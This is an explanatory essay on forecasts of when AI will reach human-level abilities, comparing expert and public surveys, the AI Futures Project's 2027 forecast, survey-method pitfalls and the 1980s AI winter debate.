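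Well-known individuals still tend to predict too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five prominent predictions by September and judged four wrong. The four included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are probably the least careful. Todd looked at company leaders more broadly and found them only a little too optimistic. He estimated that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

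Early forecasts about tests and mathematics expected progress too soon, and more recent ones expected it too late. Forecasts about household robots and many claims about replacing workers have continued to expect it too soon. Todd adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Nobody yet knows whether forecasts of human-level AI are also too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) names the lack of settled forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Short-term accuracy doesn't settle the question, because in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later.

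### Current forecasts and what they refer to

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |
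| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same as for LEAP experts | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

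People often quote LEAP's 2050 without its condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does happen, experts think there is a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%,

and it rises to 60% by 2065. The year by which AGI is more likely than not falls between the two, in the late 2050s.

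LEAP's next two waves covered risks, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and benefits, in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The AGI dates from the spring came before GPT-6 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Progress on software tasks may also have made them out of date. In the same wave, the median expert gave even odds that an agent would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, but the benchmark scores Naam cites already imply about nine hours for OpenAI.

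Sentinel, a forecasting group, brought its date forward from 2031, part of a wider shift that Croxton (2026) describes in *'I was seriously wrong'*.

### Why the dates are decades apart

The largest gap is between the same researchers' answers to two questions: when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be nearly the same, but they were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024.

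Sarma and colleagues suggest that automating every occupation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps respondents pictured particular jobs, such as surgeon or plumber, when asked about "every occupation", but thought of "every task" in the abstract. Whatever the reason, respondents can't have thought through both answers, so either date is best treated as a rough impression.

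Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some respondents how likely a milestone is by a given year, and others in which year it will reach a given probability. The first group gives later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes turning the answers into a single date by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Both steps require judgement. Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 10% chance within 20 years and 25% within 50. The year when the chance reaches 50% has to be read off a fitted curve. A curve that assumes the same chance in every year reaches 50% after about 120 years, while a logistic curve through the same two answers reaches it after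 80.

The method used to combine the curves can shift the date again. If five people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 80%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the mean is 52% and the median is 40%. HLMI by 2040 is then more likely than not according to the mean, but not according to the median.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that experts gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected this after readers objected. It had asked experts what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for the state of AI, and their average answer was 23%. That share differs from a probability because someone could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

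Whether AGI already exists can depend on how it is defined. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. In all, 66% said either that AGI already existed (22.3%) or that they expected it within five years (43.7%). Yet 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have thought a breakthrough necessary while believing that AGI had already come or would come within five years. The survey is small, but it shows that some researchers agree with McCarthy about the need for new ideas without expecting a long wait.

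Some people forecast when AI will be able to do certain work, and others forecast when it will be used for that work. Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, defines AGI in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years after that.

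Forecasts also depend heavily on who answers. The 421 people in the survey for 2025 used the same definition of HLMI as the researchers in December 2024 and answered at about the same time, but their median was 2030 instead of 2042. The organisers had found them mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI progress. AI Impacts emailed published researchers, 10% of whom replied, and probably missed many people at the leading companies, which now publish less. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists among LEAP's 277 experts, and the largest group was research staff at policy think tanks.

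People who work at AI companies have seen more of the newest systems, but they have also chosen to work there. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff, in a survey by the company, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

Because surveys differ so much, it is safer to follow one series over time than to compare different surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2040 to 2050. About a decade later, LEAP's experts gave a similar date for a different milestone, so the similar dates don't show that expert opinion stood still. AI Impacts kept its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) nearly identical to its earlier surveys, and the forecast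 date for HLMI clearly moved closer.

### The forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an AI takeoff in 2027, which they considered the single most likely year, though they thought a later date more likely than not. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own forecast as around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the date at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, with Kokotajlo's median moving from late 2029 to mid-2028.

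The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

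Their main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic. By METR's estimates, Anthropic is progressing at 2 times its old pace instead of the 1.2 times it would manage without AI, so AI speeds progress up by a factor of

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

At the two ends of METR's range for the overall pace, the factor would be about 1.2 and 2.1.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance to a factor of 1.7 by November. A result that surprising may mean that the model was wrong, or that the measurement is. Suppose METR would report such a figure 70% of the time if the speed-up was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Starting from 4%, the chance that it is real becomes

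(0.04 × 0.7) / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 23%.

Starting from 30%, the same calculation gives 75%, so the result depends heavily on how likely the speed-up seemed before the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that people should have expected the speed-up months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described what was happening inside their companies. That is a fair criticism of the 4%. Mowshowitz still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

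Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several simple extrapolations, which mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of the extrapolations extend recent trends at one company, which makes the agreement less impressive. The forecast also assumes that companies and governments won't deliberately slow development by a substantial amount. If they do, the state of AI at the end of 2027 might not show whether the group was right.

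### What no one asked about

None of these surveys included a question about when AI would achieve understanding, creativity or learning as such. Their milestones describe the work a machine can do, and sometimes its cost. Understanding in the working sense can't arrive later than HLMI, since a machine that does every task better than people must have usable world models of all its subjects. But it can arrive much earlier, as it seems to have done in parts of theoretical physics. If 2042 is the right date for HLMI, it is therefore only the latest date for understanding.

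LEAP's definition of AGI sets no such limit for creativity, because it allows a system to fail up to 10% of the tasks in each job. A physicist might spend less than a tenth of her working time deciding what to calculate, which is the part of the job that agents do worst. A panel could also agree that AGI exists even if every system still relied on notes and new releases instead of learning on the job.

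Some scenarios combine creative work with other advances. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study in which economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI could produce Pulitzer-quality media, finish years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. Someone who expected a great AI novel by 2030 but not the other advances would have had no way to say so.

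The 2027 forecast comes closest to a prediction about creativity. It depends heavily on what Lifland and colleagues call research taste, which includes judging which experiments are worth running. One of their extrapolations extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, and in the typical run of their adjusted model, AI already matches a median researcher in September 2026. At OpenAI and in METR's speedrun, the more original ideas have mostly come from people. If research taste improves more slowly than coding has, the superhuman researcher will probably arrive after 2027, even if agents do well on tests.

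## What the public expects and how expectations go wrong

In 1985 Mitchell blamed the press and the people selling AI for promises so large that real progress might look trivial beside them. Other AI researchers also worried about exaggeration, but they disagreed about whose disappointment could hurt the field. Surveys have since found that the public sometimes expects more than experts do and sometimes less.

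### The fear of an AI winter

In August 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on the problem at its annual conference, and Drew McDermott and colleagues published the discussion a year later. McDermott, who had coined "wishful mnemonics", opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. The US military's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan's "fifth generation" computer project would lead nowhere, every AI start-up would go under, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He thought even a milder version of this was unlikely. Some people were already calling the scenario an "AI winter", which is now the usual name for a period of reduced funding and interest after AI fails to meet expectations.

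Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, had just attended a seminar on AI with people from many walks of life, who hardly distinguished AI from computers in general. They hoped it would help to teach their children, and they feared surveillance, losing their jobs and becoming cogs in a machine. But Waldrop found that when lay people got down to details, they expected rather little. He had to keep raising their ideas of what AI might do, for example as a teaching machine.

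Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". For twenty years, he said, people had reacted to his research by asking whether computers couldn't already do that, and nothing in *Time* or *Newsweek* would change that. He was afraid of big business, because large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to fail and the companies' presidents to complain to senior defence officials, who could then cut research funding.

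Schank also described a property developer with a doctorate in biology who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer believed that an expert system contained everything an expert knows. When Schank told him that nobody knew how to build that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

John McDermott, who had built R1, doubted that disappointment would do much damage. He expected that customers who had hoped for too much would become better informed and be glad of a program that helped. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, predicted many failures, a shake-out among companies and continued government funding. An audience member reminded him that DARPA had funded research on speech understanding in the early 1970s, judged it a failure and cut back severely. (Britain had also reduced its support for AI after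 Lighthill's report of 1973.) Ohlander saw no chance of DARPA making such a cut again.

Mitchell's complaint about sellers applied to some scientists too. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded two AI companies, wrote *The Fifth Generation* in 1983 with the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They described a robot that would bathe old people and never tire of their stories, and a newspaper that would learn what made its reader laugh. Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's creator, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books. He thought Japan had very dim prospects of building machines that understand and judge in the usual sense of those words. Mitchell quoted his remark that people who make such promises are spending science's only capital, "its good name". Four decades later, chatbots listen patiently to old people and pick out news to suit a reader, but home robots that can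 bathe anyone are a long way off.

Much of McDermott's worst case came true. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, computers built to run AI programs, collapsed because ordinary workstations could now do the same work for less. That year the mathematician Jacob Schwartz, who thought little of expert systems, took over DARPA's computing office and cut its AI spending sharply. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle, and many companies that sold expert-system software shrank or closed. Japan's project ran until 1992 without producing the machines its promoters had described. Many researchers began calling their work something other than AI.

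These events mostly support Schank, because people with budgets made the decisions and there is little sign that magazine readers influenced them. But the money didn't disappear quite as he had predicted. Schwartz didn't need company presidents to persuade him, and cheaper hardware would have ruined the makers of Lisp machines even if every expert system had worked. Mitchell was right about the salesmen but probably overestimated the influence of the press. John McDermott was also partly right, since companies kept using rule-based programs without calling them AI. One businessman at the panel said his group was already dropping the term.

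### Public and expert dates

Researchers only recently began asking the public for dates. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, who estimated how likely this kind of machine was to exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54%, 70% and 88%. The table compares the dates by which different groups gave it a 50% chance, except for the 2023 survey, where it shows the median guess.

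| Survey of the public | What has to happen | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, 2018 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | 2026 | 2061 (2016 survey) |
| Toby Walsh, published 2018 | HLMI | 2039 | 2061 |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | Human-level AI | 2028 | 2047 (HLMI) |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2037 | 2030 |

In the three older surveys, the public expected AI decades sooner than experts did, but in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public expects it seven years later than experts do. The surveys are hard to compare, so this apparent reversal may not be real.

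GovAI asked its respondents when machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. That is an easier milestone than the one researchers were asked about in 2016, which required machines to be better than all people at every task. GovAI doubts that this difference explains a gap of 35 years, partly because a pilot survey in 2017 had given similar results. But the pilot asked about machines as intelligent as an average human being, which is also an easier milestone than the researchers', so its results don't rule out that explanation.

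The answers may also reflect guessing. A person with no opinion may choose a number near the middle of the scale. The earliest date in the survey was ten years away, so if everyone had chosen the midpoint for that date, the public's even-odds date would have been 2028, only two years from the one GovAI calculated.

Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, provides better evidence that non-experts were once more optimistic than experts, because he asked both groups the same question. However, his non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in it than most people.

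The 2023 figure comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group. American adults' median guess was two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The survey did not define these terms for respondents, according to *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. Someone who takes "general intelligence" to mean a chatbot that can discuss anything could reasonably have expected it within two years.

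LEAP asked about something much more specific, AI's 80% time horizon, and the public's answers don't fit together well. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute told its panellists that the longest horizon so far was 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. The public therefore expected a rise of 1.5 hours in about eight months. Even if the horizon kept rising at that constant rate, it would reach eight hours in the spring of 2029, but the public's forecast for eight hours was 2037. The experts' forecast of 2030 is also later than their own short-term forecast implies, but by much less.

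So the public can't have reached its 2037 estimate simply by projecting its forecast for 2026 forward. Most people have never heard of a time horizon, and many respondents probably just felt that a full day of unaided programming was a long way off.

### Whether the two groups have changed places

One explanation that fits most of these results is that people expect a lot from AI in general but little from it in specific cases, as Waldrop noticed in 1984. The public gives early dates when surveys use a grand term such as "human-level AI" and late ones when they describe a specific task. In LEAP's first three waves, in 2025, most questions were about specific results such as benchmark scores and the use of driverless taxis. The public predicted less progress than the experts on 71% of the comparable questions and more on 21%.

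In a study of broad scenarios, however, the public was not the most sceptical group, even in 2026. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and colleagues asked 401 members of the public, 52 AI experts and two other groups how far AI would get by 2030. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that the public and the AI experts both gave rapid progress somewhat more weight than superforecasters did.

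Small changes in wording can also produce answers that are hard to reconcile. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans. In it, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control, so at least 24% must have said both. A person can consider two conflicting outcomes somewhat likely, but many respondents seem to have agreed with each statement without weighing it against the other.

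The best way to find out whether opinion has changed is to ask the same question twice. LEAP twice asked its panellists what level AI would reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The table includes two polls of the American public that also repeated a question.

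| Question | Group | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's expected level by 2040 (LEAP) | Experts | 7.86 (summer 2025) | 8.06 (spring 2026) |
| Same | Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Same | Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |
| AI will change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years (Fox News) | Voters | 43% (2023) | 53% (early 2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | Public | 37% (2021) | 50% (2025) |

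The public participants in LEAP expected less from AI than its experts did from the start, and the gap widened slightly because the experts' forecasts changed more. The series doesn't go back far enough to show any earlier period when the public expected more. The public sample also consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting doesn't correct for their being more interested in AI than the average adult.

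Pew's question measures how people feel about AI, not when they expect it to advance. The AIMS survey repeated a question about when sentient AI would arrive, and the public expected it sooner in 2023 than in 2021, but the researchers had changed the wording in between.

Comparing different polls can suggest a change where there was hardly any. In 2023, 49% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, which also reports AIMS results. In October 2026 the figure was 64%, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But 19% of the respondents in 2023 said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the later poll chose one of the three answers about speed. Among people who gave an opinion in 2023, the share was

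49 / (49 + 30 + 2) ≈ 60%,

so most of the 15-point rise disappears.

There is better evidence that experts have changed their minds. In the AI Impacts surveys, their forecast date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042 in eight years. A good test would ask a new sample of the public and researchers GovAI's 2018 question at the same time, but nobody seems to have published one. Until someone does, the best explanation for the reversal is that the surveys used different questions and samples, and that experts also changed their views somewhat.

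### Why people expect too much

Names such as "expert system" partly explain why expectations go wrong, as Schank's property developer showed. Fluent speech probably has a stronger effect, because in people it nearly always comes with understanding. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that Americans attributed more of a mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021. ChatGPT came out between those years. In 2023, 20% of Americans thought some AI systems were already sentient, and 10% thought ChatGPT was (Sentience Institute, 2023). People who believe a machine already has feelings won't think human-level AI is far off.

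Films also influence what people expect of AI. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that many Americans mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when Pew asked about AI's risks. She couldn't recall a film that portrayed smartphones as sinister. Both films came out decades before ChatGPT, so many people had pictured a powerful thinking machine long before they could use anything like one.

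### Why people expect too little

The systems that experts write about are often ones that most people haven't used. Yam said that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, twice the share in 2023. AI experts overestimated how much contact people had with AI. Nearly 80% of them believed that Americans interact with it several times a day or almost constantly, but only 27% of Americans said they did. (Some of the others may not have noticed the AI in their maps or news feeds.)

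Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that in early 2026, 53% of voters, and 67% of those aged 65 and over, found AI not very useful or not at all useful in their daily lives. In the same poll, 87% of voters expected AI to change the way people live at least somewhat in the next few years. Waldrop described much the same mixture of large general hopes and modest personal ones.

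Experience with AI also goes out of date quickly. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023, saw it invent a reference and never went back is judging AI by a program far weaker than today's. The mistakes were easy to see and to repeat to friends, while a success such as a proof in number theory is hard for most people to follow. This probably lowers expectations, but the polls only show who finds AI useful, not whether people raise their forecasts after using a better model.

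Distrust of AI companies could also lower expectations, if people dismiss their claims as advertising. In the 2023 AIMS survey, only 23% of adults trusted AI companies to put safety before profits. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities thought companies were promoting AI to gain power and to replace workers.

A person who expects AI to replace workers thinks it can do useful work. The CBS poll found that people who doubted the government would make sure AI was used appropriately were especially likely to think it would eliminate jobs. Yam reported that 21% of Americans thought people were making too much of AI, while 36% thought they were making too little of it. Most people who distrust AI companies therefore seem to doubt the companies' intentions more than their technology.

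These figures also count against Mitchell's fear, at least for now. Americans have heard enormous promises about AI in the past few years, but few have concluded that the real progress is insignificant.

Low forecasts have still made the public less accurate. Todd found that the public and superforecasters underestimated the progress of the previous 18 months more than AI experts did. Forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected in 2022 gave a similar result. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk persuasion tournament* reports that educated members of the public were much less accurate than experts and superforecasters on 38 questions, some of them about AI.

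### What each mistake costs

When sellers promise too much, people who had no part in the promises may be harmed. After 1987, researchers lost funding for work that no one had oversold, and companies that had bought Lisp machines were left with equipment that few suppliers would support. Bad forecasts can also mislead people who are planning for the long term. In his 2016 prediction about radiologists, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. A country that had followed his advice would now have a serious shortage.

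In 1984 the panel feared that people would abandon AI because it had disappointed them, but most critics in the 2026 backlash object to what they think AI will be able to do. About eight in ten Americans told AP's pollsters that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told AP that he could picture driverless trucks running on his interstate around the clock.

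Most critics want to slow AI down rather than stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the country needed it to compete and that it could lead to medical discoveries. In 1984, Waldrop advised researchers to address the public's fears directly, because he thought those fears were as strong as the public's hopes and had some basis.

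People who expect too little of AI have less time to prepare than they think. A student who starts a four-year degree in software engineering in 2026 will graduate in 2030. The median forecast of LEAP's public is that agents won't be able to complete eight-hour programming tasks 80% of the time until 2037. But the best agent could complete three-hour tasks at that rate in May 2026, and in October Todd thought agents were on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. Agents may therefore reach eight hours well before the student graduates. The student has reason to choose courses more carefully than the public's forecast would suggest, but not to give up the degree, because agents still do much worse on the work that companies give them.

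Portfolio notes that the date determines how long governments have to deal with safety problems. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated AI mainly by intended use, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out while legislators were still negotiating, so they had to add rules for such models to a law that was already well advanced. They finished it only in 2024.
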